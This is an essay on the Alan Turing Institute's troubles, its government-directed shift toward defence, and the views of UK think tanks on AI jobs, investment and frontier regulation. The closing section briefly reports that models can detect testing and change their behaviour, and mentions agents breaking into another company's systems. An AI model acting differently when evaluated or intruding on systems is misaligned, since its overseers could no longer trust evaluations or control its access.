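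One of his examples is Michael Wooldridge, the Turing's director of foundational AI from 2022 to 2024, who described language models as "prompt completion" and compared them to a phone's predictive text. This is weak evidence, because the description is broadly accurate and someone can know how a model works and still think it important.

The Turing's senior researchers replied that language models had surprised the whole world. But British newspapers had covered GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in 2019, and the widely read *State of AI Report* discussed language models that year. Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, co-wrote the report. Innes herself told the Lords in September 2023 that the models had "been current in the research community for some time", which suggests that the national institute for AI should have been less surprised than most.

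Adrian Smith, her predecessor, pointed to numerous briefings for officials, but his reply as Chalmers quotes it gives no dates. The Alan Turing Institute (2023) also sent the Lords inquiry a written response drawing on its researchers' views. These replies show that the Turing could offer expertise once people started asking for it, but not that it had raised the alarm beforehand.

A better defence of the Turing is that warning ministers was never clearly its job. EPSRC's review panel found that nobody had defined the institute's role in advising government, and thought that a large advisory role would need a mandate from above EPSRC and much more money. The government's AI Council, which did have the job of advising ministers, also overlooked language models in its 2021 roadmap. Even the panel's review, written in the year after ChatGPT's release, does not discuss them.

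Crowcroft also says that about ten years ago Edinburgh lost the chance to build the first large language model because of the cost of storing a few terabytes of web pages. He does not say who refused to pay, and a model from that time would have lacked the transformer design, which dates from 2017. If the story is true, some British researchers saw the opportunity early but could not get the fairly small sum they needed to pursue it.

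### The work its defenders point to

The Turing's supporters judge it by its work on practical problems, which is closer to what Osborne had announced. The institute gave EPSRC's panel a list of its best work, and the panel picked out several more examples. Its 2019 guidance on AI ethics was in use in a dozen government departments. It also worked with the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, to write guidance on how organisations should explain decisions made with the help of AI. This is useful to someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan.

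The Turing also advised on the Online Safety Bill. Innes told the Lords that a project to track online abuse had found that half of the abusive tweets it studied were aimed at 12 Premier League footballers. A club or platform can act on a finding that specific much more easily than on a general warning about abuse.

In health, the SPARRA project predicts which patients are likely to need hospital care again, so that doctors can step in sooner. Other researchers built digital twins of patients' hearts to help tailor treatment. IceNet predicts Arctic sea ice six months ahead with about a two-thousandth of the computing power of older methods. Project Bluebird tested an AI system that could control a section of airspace.

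This work was valuable, though the panel noted that some of the health benefits were still only potential. It does not answer the complaint about language models, but it shows that Goodson's word "irrelevant" applied to only one part of AI. It also shows that the Turing was often doing what its founders had asked for, while its critics judged it as a frontier laboratory.

The two sides agree only about security. The panel praised CETaS, which opened in 2022, for bringing researchers and policymakers together. Chalmers thought it worth saving even if the government reconsidered the rest of the institute, and a security researcher at Google DeepMind told him it was "the best bit of Turing". He was much harsher about the Turing's public policy programmes, which he thought mostly restated familiar problems such as the risks of facial recognition.

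Opinions of the Turing's help to government also varied by department. A former government insider told Chalmers that a piece of Covid-19 analysis took 18 months, when a good team could have done it in one month. The review panel praised a laboratory that the Turing ran with the Royal Statistical Society to answer the government's questions about the pandemic. But the panel also heard from departments that had found the Turing too slow, which makes the insider's anonymous complaint more believable.

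### Turing 2.0 and the staff revolt

The Alan Turing Institute's March 2023 strategy, *Turing 2.0*, was meant to replace many scattered projects with three "grand challenges": health, the environment, and defence and national security. The review panel liked the idea but could not tell which existing projects would stop, the hardest decision, which the strategy had left for later.

The panel had also asked for more diversity among senior leaders. Within months the Turing appointed four men as directors of science and innovation, covering health, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research. In March 2024 more than 180 people signed a letter to Innes and two other senior managers, according to Personnel Today's *Alan Turing Institute employees question commitment to diversity*. The signatories questioned whether the Turing was living up to its commitment to inclusion,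 but did not ask it to reverse the appointments.

By December the dispute had spread to the whole management. BBC News' *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* reports that 93 members of staff signed a letter that month expressing a lack of confidence in the leadership team. They complained about governance, transparency, diversity, the institute's new direction and planned redundancies.

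BusinessCloud reports that job losses came to around 10% of the workforce and that the Turing closed or transferred a quarter of its projects. Many of these dealt with online safety, health inequality and AI ethics, which had been central to much of its defenders' case. Staff called the process abrupt and badly explained. The government had recently awarded the Turing £100 million, which made the cuts look stranger still, but this core grant was only part of its income and was meant for a few large programmes.

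Innes defended the cuts in a spring 2025 interview, quoted in Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*, saying she wanted "a much more focused agenda on a small number of problems". The panel had asked for roughly this, but it had also told the Turing to continue its work on responsible AI and to serve researchers across the whole country, and no set of cuts could have satisfied all three requests.

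### Poor leadership or an impossible design?

The case against the institute's design is strong. The slow decisions, part-time researchers and competing funders predated Innes, and a different chief executive would have had the same board. Britain has put about 80% of its public research money through universities, according to Chalmers, compared with 40% to 60% in many similar countries, so few other bodies could have hosted a national institute.

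The Turing's defence programme, which included CETaS, succeeded largely because the institute's usual arrangements did not apply to it. It had its own team and research agenda, dealt directly with the security services, and relied less on academics than the rest of the institute did. Its success is therefore weak evidence that good managers could succeed under the usual arrangements. The institute's leaders could perhaps have copied the programme in health if they had found a partner as committed as GCHQ.

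The design does not excuse everything, though. A director could have written to a minister about GPT-3 in 2020 despite the universities' vetoes, and those vetoes did not make the Turing publish a strategy in 2023 that hardly mentioned language models. Managers are responsible for timesheets however an institute is governed. Innes inherited the strategy and most of the conflicts, but she was responsible for how the Turing explained the redundancies to the people who might lose their jobs.

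The Turing's structure best explains why it could not change direction, but its leaders bear more of the blame for failing to see that it needed to. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025) reports that the Centre for British Progress called for a "complete overhaul" of both leadership and governance. The Centre published this call in July 2025, the same month the technology secretary told the Turing to concentrate on defence.

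## What happened when ministers told the Turing to concentrate on defence?

In early July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, the Turing's chair, asking him to put defence at the centre of the institute's work. By the following summer the Turing had a new chief executive, Gurr had left, and three quarters of its projects had gone. The Turing had begun cutting projects before Kyle wrote, so his letter caused less of this than it seems.

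### What Kyle asked for

Kyle wanted the Turing to "prioritise defence, national security and sovereign capabilities". The institute's strategy, Turing 2.0, gave health and the environment the same standing as defence. In a letter quoted in Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*, Kyle wrote that non-defence work "would need to be reoriented" to serve the new priority. He also in effect asked for different executives, ones with a "relevant background and sector knowledge".

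On money, the letter mixed promises with a warning. Villegas (2025), in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*, and other reports give these terms:

- The Turing should keep the funding it needed to carry out its current reforms.
- Government would hold its defence and security research funding at the existing level for three years, place more defence staff inside the institute and supply it with research problems.
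- Ministers might review the longer-term funding arrangement in 2026, and further investment would depend on "delivery of the vision".
- The reforms should make the Turing less dependent on government money from 2026–27.

The last point is hard to reconcile with the others. The main buyers of defence research in Britain are the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies, so an institute that does more of it will usually need more public money. Foundations that paid for health research would also have less reason to keep funding the institute.

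Keir Starmer had just accepted a NATO target of spending 5% of national income on defence by 2035, of which up to 1.5 points can go on wider security. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that when Downing Street was asked whether the Turing's grant would count, it said the 1.5% would include investments in the resilience of society. Meeting the target seems an unlikely motive, because the core grant is only about £20 million a year and 1.5% of national income is more than £40 billion. Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, which supplies software to the armed forces, supported Kyle, saying Britain was in an AI arms race.

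Gurr and Jean Innes, the chief executive, published their reply on 15 August. According to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025), they agreed to "step up" defence work and build closer ties with the security services. They would continue work on health and the environment where it supported the government's aims and the interests of private funders. The BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* describes a letter to staff in which Gurr said defence should not be the "sole focus". He had already set up a working group of officials and Turing staff.

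The day before the public reply, Alex Chalmers wrote in UnHerd that Gurr and Innes had both told staff they had no plans to change the institute's focus. Both accounts could be true, because the Turing already did defence work and the board committed itself to very little by promising more of it without naming anything that would stop.

### The complaint to the Charity Commission

Kyle's letter also led Turing staff to take their quarrel with managers to the charity regulator. In August a group of employees sent the Charity Commission an anonymous complaint summarising eight issues. According to BBC News, which saw the complaint, they accused the leadership of misusing public funds, failing to deliver the charity's mission and presiding over a culture of "fear and defensiveness". They alleged that some spending decisions had no measurable results and showed no sign of oversight by trustees.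 The staff had raised these concerns with Gurr and other leaders and thought that nothing meaningful had followed.

They also warned that the government might withdraw its £100 million grant, and that the institute could then collapse. That went further than Kyle's letter, which put future investment in doubt but supported funding for the current reforms. But the institute is a charity that gets most of its income from government, so they had good reason to worry about a minister's hints.

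Chalmers dismissed the complainants as people whose own projects faced closure. They were anonymous, so this is hard to check, and their complaints about the accounts could be right even if it is true. UKRI's auditors had already found that the Turing could not properly trace some of its research spending. The staff also agreed with Kyle that the institute needed new leaders, but for different reasons.

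An earlier complaint had gone to UKRI, the Turing's funder. The Turing said that an independent investigation of it had found no concerns. But in Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025), UKRI said it had not investigated the complaint directly and had passed it to the Turing's own whistleblowing team, because the institute is a separate legal body. The Turing may have then hired an outside investigator.

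By early September the Charity Commission had opened a regulatory compliance case into the Turing. The Commission uses such cases to determine whether trustees have met their duties under charity law, according to Withers' *Charity Commission concludes compliance case into Sentebale*, which covers a dispute at another charity. It closed the Turing's case in March 2026. It gave the trustees formal advice and guidance on their duties, including financial oversight and managing organisational change, and warned that it could return to the matter if they ignored the advice.

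Formal guidance is among the mildest actions the Commission can take. It reminds trustees of their existing duties and is neither an order nor a penalty. It matters mainly if trustees ignore it and later get into trouble, because they can then hardly claim that they didn't know their duties.

A statutory inquiry is far more serious, since it lets the regulator demand evidence and can lead to trustees being suspended. The Charity Commission's *Charity inquiry Burkes Peerage Foundation* describes what prompted one such inquiry. The charity had declared income and spending of exactly £10,000 in each of five years, while significantly more money passed through its bank account. The Commission did not open an inquiry into the Turing.

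The outcome therefore neither established that anyone had misused public money nor cleared the leadership. *Charity Commission warns Alan Turing Institute of its legal duties after complaints* quotes an observer who took the guidance to mean that the regulator was not fully satisfied with the trustees. That is a fair reading, since a regulator with no doubts about a board would have little reason to advise it on financial oversight. But the Commission also gives such guidance to trustees who have already acted on a problem, as it did in a safeguarding case at another charity. Closing the case also did not settle whether the Turing should concentrate on defence, which is for the trustees to decide within the charity's purposes.

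### New leaders and fewer projects

Innes announced her resignation on 4 September 2025. She would stay until the Turing finished its reorganisation later that year, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down*. Jonathan Starck, the chief technology officer, had already left in May after eight months. Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, who directed a well-regarded programme that helped public bodies use AI, had resigned their posts in July.

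Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in a Cabinet reshuffle the same month as Innes's announcement, but the government kept Kyle's policy. Two weeks after the announcement, Lord Vallance, then science minister, told the Lords that the government was working with UKRI and the Turing to deliver Kyle's vision, as Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) records.

George Williamson took over as chief executive in May 2026. Gurr had left that spring for a five-year term as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*. Both people who had answered Kyle's letter had now left, so others would have to carry out what they had promised.

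In April 2025, three months before Kyle's letter, the Turing's chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said the institute would take forward only 22 of its 104 projects. By the autumn it had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit its new direction, slightly fewer than the 82 implied by Girolami's figures. Computer Weekly attributed this change to Kyle, but his letter probably had more influence on which work would grow afterwards.

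The project count also exaggerates how much the institute shrank. Three quarters of the Turing's projects were ending, but it had told only about 50 of its more than 400 employees, roughly one in eight, that they were at risk of redundancy. Many of those projects must have been small, or their staff must have moved to other work. In August, however, Gurr and Innes warned that more people would lose their jobs or not have their contracts renewed.

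The first new security project was a mission to develop tools that protect energy, transport and utilities from cyber attacks. The Turing also planned to expand its work with defence and security bodies on AI security, "protective sensing" and the assessment of strategic threats. The board asked Blythe Crawford, a former senior Royal Air Force officer, to advise on how far the institute could support the government's ambitions, with recommendations due that November.

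The focus on defence expanded work the Turing was already doing through its Defence Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, a centre for AI in cyber defence, and CETaS. CETaS came out of the upheaval in a stronger position than most of the institute because it already specialised in security policy. In November 2026 it published a roadmap on AI sovereignty, the part of Kyle's request least related to weapons.

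### The two findings of 2026

UKRI published the results of a midterm review in April 2026. The panel found strong foundations and scientific excellence, but thought that the Turing's value for money and its fit with national strategy were "not yet satisfactory". UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* lists its main recommendations:

- a single mission, with national resilience, security and defence at its core
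- clearer priorities and stronger governance
- the return of outside scientific advice and scrutiny
- better relations with the institute's main partners, who should have seats on the board
- a framework for judging value for money, agreed with EPSRC

EPSRC's panel had told the Turing some of this two years earlier. The call to bring back outside scientific advice is more worrying, because it implies the institute had dropped a safeguard while deciding which research to end.

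The first recommendation gave ministers much of what Kyle had wanted, but this time it came from the body that controls the grant. UKRI calls the review independent, and there is no evidence that anyone told the panel what to conclude. But Vallance had said seven months earlier that UKRI was helping to deliver the minister's vision. The review is therefore good evidence about the Turing's management, but weaker evidence that defence was the right mission for it.

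UKRI also said it would help Williamson prepare a plan and a set of "critical success factors" by September 2026, which would then be independently assessed. The review reported on 30 November was probably that assessment. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) describes it as an academic review and calls it a midterm review, the term UKRI had used in April, so it seems to be a second stage of the same process. If it was the promised assessment, its criteria would have been the success factors in Williamson's plan.

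The November review found "positive progress" on value for money and judged the institute to be on the right trajectory. This was better news than the Turing had received for some time, but the progress was relative to April, and the institute could have improved a good deal and still be unsatisfactory. Williamson had been in post for about six months and his plan had been due only two months before, so reviewers could judge whether the Turing now had sensible priorities and proper cost controls, but hardly whether its cyber tools worked.

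Meanwhile, successive statements had moved defence closer to the centre, while leaving some room for other work:

| Date | Who | Place of defence | Health and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Kyle | The main priority | To be redirected to support it |
| August 2025 | Gurr and Innes | Larger, but not the sole focus | Continue where they suit government and private funders |
| November 2025 | Baroness Lloyd, for the government | One of three "grand challenges" | The other two |
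| April 2026 | UKRI's panel | At the core of a single mission, with resilience and security | Would have to fit that mission |
| October 2026 | Williamson | Part of national resilience | Climate counts as a matter of national security |

Lloyd was asked whether cyber defence would take money from other AI research. In the answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Lloyd described the framework but did not promise to protect any of that money.

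These positions can coexist because "resilience" can be read broadly. Williamson's plans, as UA.News summarises them, include weather forecasting, agriculture and the detection of disinformation. A flood forecast does make the country more resilient, so the label is reasonable. But if it is stretched to cover almost any useful research, the Turing will again be choosing among too many subjects, which is how its troubles began.

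### Can a minister steer a charity through its grant?

The Turing's trustees, not ministers, are legally responsible for controlling its work, and they must use its money for its charitable purposes. They may accept a grant with conditions if they judge that the work will further those purposes, but they cannot do something simply because a minister wants it.

A spokesperson for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that because the Turing relied so heavily on public money, it was "fair that we have some kind of input". The department had a good case. Taxpayers had paid for a national institute, two sets of reviewers had found its priorities unclear, and a minister is easier to hold to account when he says openly what he wants to fund than when he hints at it in private. Kyle did not dismiss anyone or rewrite the charity's purposes. The trustees could refuse his request,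 though he could then spend the money elsewhere.

In practice the board had little freedom to refuse Kyle. The Turing's income in the year to March 2024 was £45 million, mostly from government, so refusing would have risked closing the institute. Saving a charity from collapse is a legitimate reason to accept a funder's terms. But because the trustees had that reason, their agreement is weak evidence that they thought defence was the best use of the Turing.

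Ministers were inconsistent about how independent the institute was. On 18 September 2025 Vallance spoke of delivering Kyle's vision. The next day, in a reply also published by Parallel Parliament, he said the Turing was an independent organisation and was handling its consultations on cutting projects internally. This was legally correct, but it let the government shape the outcome while leaving the institute's managers to answer for it.

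The 2017 law on research funding also gives researchers some protection from ministers. Under it, ministers should take into account the principle that individual research proposals are best decided after an evaluation of their quality, but they can also direct how UKRI spends its grant. Chalmers slightly overstates the protection in arguing that ministers approve UKRI's strategy and cannot then interfere in its funding decisions. Asking a national institute to favour defence falls somewhere between choosing a project and setting a budget. Some academics still saw Kyle's letter as an attack on their freedom, according to Chalmers, who had little sympathy with them.

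The strongest objection concerns the advice the Turing gives to government. A minister deciding whether the police should use facial recognition is better served by researchers whose jobs don't depend on the answer. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wanted the institute to provide "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI. In Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025), he accepted that a focus on defence was not wrong in itself, but called making it virtually the institute's only subject a "perversion" of the original mission. The same article reports that Turing executives allegedly told a staff meeting that digital society and policy did not interest ministers. If so, the government had less to lose from critical research on those subjects, because the institute was already inclined to drop it.

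### Does defence suit a university partnership?

Some security research needs both the expertise of universities and the access to sensitive data that security bodies have. Software that spots an intruder in a water company's control system, for example, has to learn what normal operation looks like from records of real commands to the pumps. The company will not publish those records, because an attacker could learn from them too. An institute with vetted staff and secure computers can hold the data and bring in mathematicians, which a single university would struggle to do. This fits Kyle's request for research that neither industry nor individual universities would undertake.

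The need is also real. Chalmers cites a parliamentary committee that found "a gap between rhetoric and reality" in the Ministry of Defence's use of AI, with few systems getting beyond small experiments. He thinks Britain should do more of its own research on drones, sensors and electronic warfare. But the committee mainly complained that the armed forces had failed to adopt what already existed. Better research at the Turing would not fix that unless the ministry also got better at buying and using the results.

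Secrecy makes the partnership harder. Academics build their careers on published work, and a research charity normally has to share useful findings with the public. Many AI researchers at British universities are foreign nationals, who may not be able to get security clearance. A doctoral student from India could help improve a public forecast of Arctic sea ice, but might be excluded from discussions with the Royal Navy about how the same forecast affected its submarines.

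The Turing's defence programme did well partly because it operated separately from the university partners. If the Turing expands the programme on the same lines, it will depend less on the universities it was founded to bring together, but bringing in many more part-time professors may undo what made the programme work.

Chalmers thought that moving defence research out of government and into a well-funded institute could help, but he doubted that ministers had the power to turn the Turing into one. A new institute would have avoided the conflict with the universities, but it would have taken years to set up and left the government to decide what to do with the Turing. Keeping defence research inside the Turing makes most sense for problems like the water company's, where much of the method can be public even if the data cannot. A university partnership has much less to offer for weapons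 and intelligence work, where almost everything is secret.

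## What do think tanks close to the political parties want from AI?

Ministers could push the Turing towards defence because they controlled its grant. But a think tank close to the governing party can also influence the government, since its former staff may now be ministers or advisers. Think tanks near Labour have mostly asked who will gain from AI, while those on the right have written more about growth and how slowly the state changes. The two groups still want similar things on some practical questions.

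### What ties a think tank to a party

IPPR and Policy Exchange are charities, so neither may support a party, but both have political ties through their founders and staff. Clive Hollick and John Eatwell, who both became Labour peers, set up IPPR in the 1980s. IPPR calls itself independent but advertises its former staff in Downing Street, the cabinet and Parliament. Francis Maude and other Conservatives founded Policy Exchange in 2002. Ed de Minckwitz, who wrote its 2025 report on AI and government, had been chief of staff to Oliver Dowden, the Conservative deputy prime minister, according to Policy Exchange's *Ed de Minckwitz*.

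Events at party conferences are weaker evidence of party ties. Onward, which calls itself centre-right, lists its events at the 2025 Conservative conference, but charities with no party ties also go to such conferences. A better test is whom a think tank is trying to help. The Fabian Society, a membership body affiliated to Labour, has published a report on 150 seats that Labour did not hold and hoped to win, which a charity could hardly do. Five Labour MPs introduced the Fabian Society's *Common Endeavour* (2026), a pamphlet on "building a stronger Britain".

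These think tanks' papers are not party policy. Fabian Society publications carry a notice that they give only their authors' views, and that the society has merely approved them as worth considering within the labour movement.

The free-market institutes' party ties are harder to classify. The Centre for Policy Studies is clearly Conservative in origin, since Keith Joseph and Margaret Thatcher founded it in 1974. The Adam Smith Institute bases its positions on free-market doctrine and will criticise a Conservative government that departs from it.

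### IPPR's eight million jobs

IPPR's best-known work on AI is its March 2024 warning that Britain could lose up to 8 million jobs. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2024), in *Transformed by AI*, assessed which of 22,000 work tasks generative AI could perform. IPPR's *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024) puts the share at 11% with the tools available then, rising to 59% if companies integrated AI more deeply. Back-office, entry-level and part-time jobs were the most exposed, and women's jobs were more exposed than men's.

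Exposure means only that AI could do the task. The employer still has to choose between replacing the worker and "augmentation", which means using AI to help the same worker produce more. IPPR therefore modelled three outcomes for the deeper wave of adoption, which Workplace Insight's *Up to 8 million UK jobs already at risk from AI* sets out:

| Scenario | Jobs lost | Gain in GDP |
|---|---|---|
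| Employers replace every exposed job | 7.9 million | None |
| Central scenario | 4.4 million | 6.3%, or £144 billion a year |
| Employers augment every exposed job | None | 13%, or £306 billion a year |

If AI halves the time that ten clerks in an insurance office need to settle a claim, the firm could keep five clerks and settle as many claims as before. National output then wouldn't rise unless the other five found new work. If the firm kept all ten, they could settle twice as many claims, but people don't have twice as many accidents because claims are cheaper to process, so full augmentation isn't really available in this office. IPPR's worst case leaves out new work for the people who lose their jobs, and its best case leaves out the need for customers to buy everything the remaining staff could now produce.

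The central scenario is close to a weighted average of the two extremes. In it, employers keep 3.5 million of the 7.9 million exposed jobs (44%), and 44% of £306 billion is about £136 billion, close to IPPR's £144 billion. The results therefore depend heavily on the share of jobs that employers keep, which IPPR assumed for illustration. *AI 'job apocalypse' could displace eight million UK jobs, warns study* (Robson, 2024) reported that the government called the research "hugely speculative". That is a fair criticism of the headline, which used the worst case, but a less fair one of the research, since IPPR had said that policy could change the outcome. TBI's projections later that year allowed for new kinds of work and produced much smaller rises in unemployment.

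IPPR went on using the extremes. In IPPR's *Government’s AI Action Plan is a first step* (2025), Carsten Jung, its head of AI, contrasted eight million lost jobs with a gain of up to £306 billion, and left out the central scenario. IPPR's *The direction of AI innovation in the UK* cites the earlier work as showing that AI could "help raise growth by 13 per cent". This is a large mistake, because the original figure was a 13% rise in the size of the economy. A 13% rise in the growth rate would only take it from, for example, 1.5% a year to about 1.7%.

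By February 2025 IPPR thought that generative AI could transform up to 70% of tasks in the "knowledge economy", meaning mostly office and professional work (*Revealed*, 2025). Its main AI paper of the following year, *Acceleration is not a strategy* (Powell and Jung, 2026), drops the eight million figure and says instead that economic predictions "vary wildly".

IPPR has also begun to ask workers how AI has already affected them. In a survey published in May (IPPR, 2026), one in five said AI was making their job worse, and one in 25 said they had already lost their job to it. If the second figure held across a workforce of more than 30 million, well over a million people would have lost work to AI. Otto, in *The government must act now to ensure the AI transition benefits everybody*, puts the entire rise in unemployment since the end of 2022 at nearly half a million. Both figures could be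 right if most of those people quickly found other jobs. It seems more likely that some of them blamed AI for redundancies with several causes, so the survey is better evidence of how people feel about AI at work than of how many jobs it has eliminated.

### Who should gain from automation?

In 2024 IPPR mainly wanted to influence employers' choices. According to *Transformed by AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, IPPR proposed tax incentives or subsidies for using AI to augment workers' jobs, and support for green jobs because AI could do less of the work in them. It also proposed rules to keep people responsible for important decisions in fields such as health.

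Two years later IPPR also wanted to give workers more power. Its *Strike while AI is hot* warns that any windfall from automation would probably reach people unevenly. Lewis Silkin's *Strike while the AI is hot* (2026) lists the remedies, including a legal duty on employers to consult workers and unions about AI, a levy to pay for retraining, and "portable benefits", which usually means entitlements that workers keep when they change jobs.

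A duty to consult gives workers only modest power. If a council planned to hand its call centre to an AI agent, the staff could explain which callers would struggle with it, but the council could still go ahead. Paul Nowak, the head of the Trades Union Congress, wants AI "designed, governed and negotiated by and for workers". Negotiation would give workers more power than consultation, because an employer has to offer something to get their agreement.

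Tax reform would affect more workplaces. Powell and Jung argue that many countries' tax breaks on software reward firms for automating jobs. In Britain, employer's National Insurance adds to this incentive. A large firm pays £3,750 a year in these contributions for a clerk on £30,000, bringing the total to £33,750. The firm would therefore replace the clerk with software costing £32,000 a year, even though the software costs more than the clerk before tax.

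Rewarding augmentation through the tax system is difficult because the tax office would have to distinguish it from replacement. Software that lets one clerk do the work of two augments one clerk while replacing the other, and the firm may not decide which effect it wanted until a year after buying it. A lower tax on employment would avoid this problem, but it would cost the Treasury money on every job, including the many that AI does not threaten. Powell and Jung suggest that governments consider higher taxes on capital income in the longer term, which could make up the lost revenue.

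They also want the public to own part of the industry. The government's Sovereign AI unit already takes stakes in startups, and Powell and Jung would pay some of the profits to citizens as dividends or use them to support people whose jobs are most exposed to AI. They argue that the public should own some of the companies that develop models and some of those that use them, as insurance, because nobody knows which will receive the gains from AI.

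The present fund is far too small for that. If its £500 million earned 10% a year and ministers shared out the £50 million, each adult would receive less than £1. Shared among 100,000 people who had lost their jobs, it would be £500 each, which would help but would hardly pay for a new start. A fund that invested only in British startups would also miss the gains if they went to American developers, one of the outcomes the insurance is supposed to cover.

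Otto, a senior researcher at the Fabian Society, wants tax, social security and skills reformed together. In January 2026 the society also published an article by Anna Ganley, who runs the Society of Authors, asking for tighter rules to protect authors' copyright against AI. IPPR has approached a similar problem through competition law. In its research on news, summarised in Smart Thinking's *Policy area*, 24% of people said they used AI to look for information every week. Powell and Jung say that publishers' traffic collapsed after Google put AI answers into its search engine, and they want the competition regulator to make Google negotiate fair terms with publishers.

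A stricter copyright law would bind every developer, including British startups, which would find it harder than Google to pay for licences. An order under competition law would bind only Google, so it would not help a novelist whose books another company had used to train its model.

Writers on the right disagree about jobs. Lawson, in *These are the droids you're looking for*, an early paper for the Adam Smith Institute, thought that 30–40% of British work was at high risk of automation but was still optimistic. He warned against the "Luddite fallacy", the belief that machines which destroy some jobs must leave fewer jobs overall. The Adam Smith Institute's *Embrace AI to kickstart 4th industrial revolution* adds that greater prosperity would "enable us to help anyone who loses out". History mostly supports Lawson on the number of jobs. The promise of help is weaker, because a country that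 can afford to compensate people who lose their jobs may still choose not to.

Onward was gloomier in 2023. It warned that this wave of automation differed from earlier ones because AI could do creative and cognitive work, including well-paid jobs that people love, according to Future of Work Hub's *The generative AI revolution*. Onward's view is closer to IPPR's than to the Adam Smith Institute's.

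### How far should the state direct investment?

Powell and Jung propose "AI directionism", the idea that shaping AI towards public value deserves as much effort as growing the industry. They argue that governments have been trying either to speed AI up or to guard against particular risks, without deciding what the technology is for. They think this is why a public backlash is building. The British government's showpiece projects include help with planning decisions and a tool that converts text to British spelling, which are small benefits compared with the risks the public has to accept.

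Their main evidence is a database of 3,200 organisations that sell AI or use it in what they offer. About 85% of the applications were meant to improve how organisations work in general, and only 15% to solve a specific problem in a specific sector. In health, many more firms worked on clinical tools than on preventing illness. The figures show where companies see customers, but they don't show that the 85% is wasted. A general tool that writes letters can save time in a hospital as well as in a bank, and the number of firms is little guide to how much good each product does.

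Three of their proposals would change what companies build:

- The government would place AI engineers inside schools, hospitals and councils, where they could find out what staff need before anyone buys a product. The Ministry of Justice has tried this.
- Public bodies would pay for results, such as fewer hospital admissions, instead of software licences.
- Regulation would create demand, as the rule on electric cars does by making manufacturers sell a rising share of them each year. Powell and Jung would require a rising share of data centres to use AI to move their electricity use away from peak hours.

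Paying for results is difficult because admissions might fall for other reasons, such as a mild winter, and the supplier would still be paid. The hospital would need a comparison with similar patients who didn't use the software, and Powell and Jung acknowledge that governments have little capacity to buy services this way. The data-centre rule is flawed because it would make operators use AI even if a timer could lower their demand at six in the evening, which is what the country needs.

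The embedded engineers are the most convincing of the three, partly because a failed experiment in one hospital does little damage. The engineers would need some cooperation from the people whose work they changed. The Fabian report *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026) draws on a survey and focus groups of civil servants in the FDA, the union for senior officials, which supported the project. Otto and Donaghy think the Labour government's reforms have put Britain on a "solid trajectory" in digital government, but that progress will last only if ministers take a more strategic approach. Union members have an interest in keeping civil servants central to the plan, but they also know which government databases don't work.

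Others on the left want to change who owns the technology. In *Code Dependency*, published in the Labour-leaning journal *Renewal*, Shearer and Davies (2025) call Labour's language on AI "bullish and deferential" and warn that its plans could strengthen the technology monopolies. They want wider access to AI, independent research and forms of ownership that serve the public. Powell and Jung draw on later work by Shearer and Davies to argue for being a "fast follower", which waits to see which inventions are valuable and then finds a cheaper way to make them. They also thanked Davies for his advice, so the agreement between the two papers is not entirely independent.

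Think tanks on the right have proposed some large public projects. Onward's *Create state-owned Great British GPT, government urged* links to press coverage of its call for a state-owned language model, which goes further than IPPR's proposal for stakes in private companies. Onward's *Generative AI Revolution* (2023) argues for acting quickly because investors had put $11 billion into the pursuit of human-level AI in three months, more than in the previous ten years combined. That figure is also a good argument against a state-owned model, since the Treasury would have had to keep up with that spending.

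*Tipping Point*, an Adam Smith Institute paper by Axiotes and Bolland, recommended a British Compute Reserve. Private cloud companies would supply it, and government would commit in advance to buying time on their machines for research, departments and non-profit organisations. It also proposed that universities use public supercomputers for AI safety research, because private laboratories with far more compute were crowding the universities out. This is a conventional free-market case for public spending, since a company that pays for safety research can't keep all of the benefit.

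Burnham became prime minister with a philosophy he calls "Manchesterism", which Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a focus on regional investment and on moving power out of Westminster. This fits IPPR's wish to direct investment better than it fits a market that builds wherever land and electricity are cheapest. But IPPR also wants a central unit to coordinate what government buys, and a mayor in Manchester might want to make her own purchasing decisions.

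### Should there be a law on frontier AI?

IPPR makes a strong case for worrying about frontier models but asks for surprisingly little legislation. Powell and Jung write that models can now detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and that leading companies have dropped firm promises to hold back dangerous models. They call work on safety and governance "essential". Yet none of the nine priorities in their guide for governments is a law on frontier AI, although they note that Labour's AI bill had been delayed.

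Powell and Jung propose compulsory audits of high-risk AI products by independent experts. They present this partly as industrial policy, since the audits would create customers for European companies that check AI systems. Much would depend on the meaning of "high-risk", which they do not define. If it referred to how people use a product, the audits would cover software that decides which patients a hospital sees first. But they might come too late for a frontier model that can find flaws in the electricity network's software, because such a model is dangerous before anyone has turned it into a product.

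On the right, Feeney (2023) challenged common fears about AI in *Regulating artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Centre for Policy Studies published three weeks before the Bletchley summit. He looked for rules that would support safe use and reassure the public without stifling innovation. His doubts about catastrophe were easier to hold in 2023, before OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, but his concern about badly drafted rules has held up better.

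Axiotes and Bolland are harder to label because they want Britain to lead the world in permissive regulation, but also accept that developers don't fully understand their models and might not be able to control larger ones. They propose research to solve these problems. If it went well, Britain would have safer models and few rules, but if it showed that a model was unsafe, ministers in a permissive system might have no way to stop the company from selling it.

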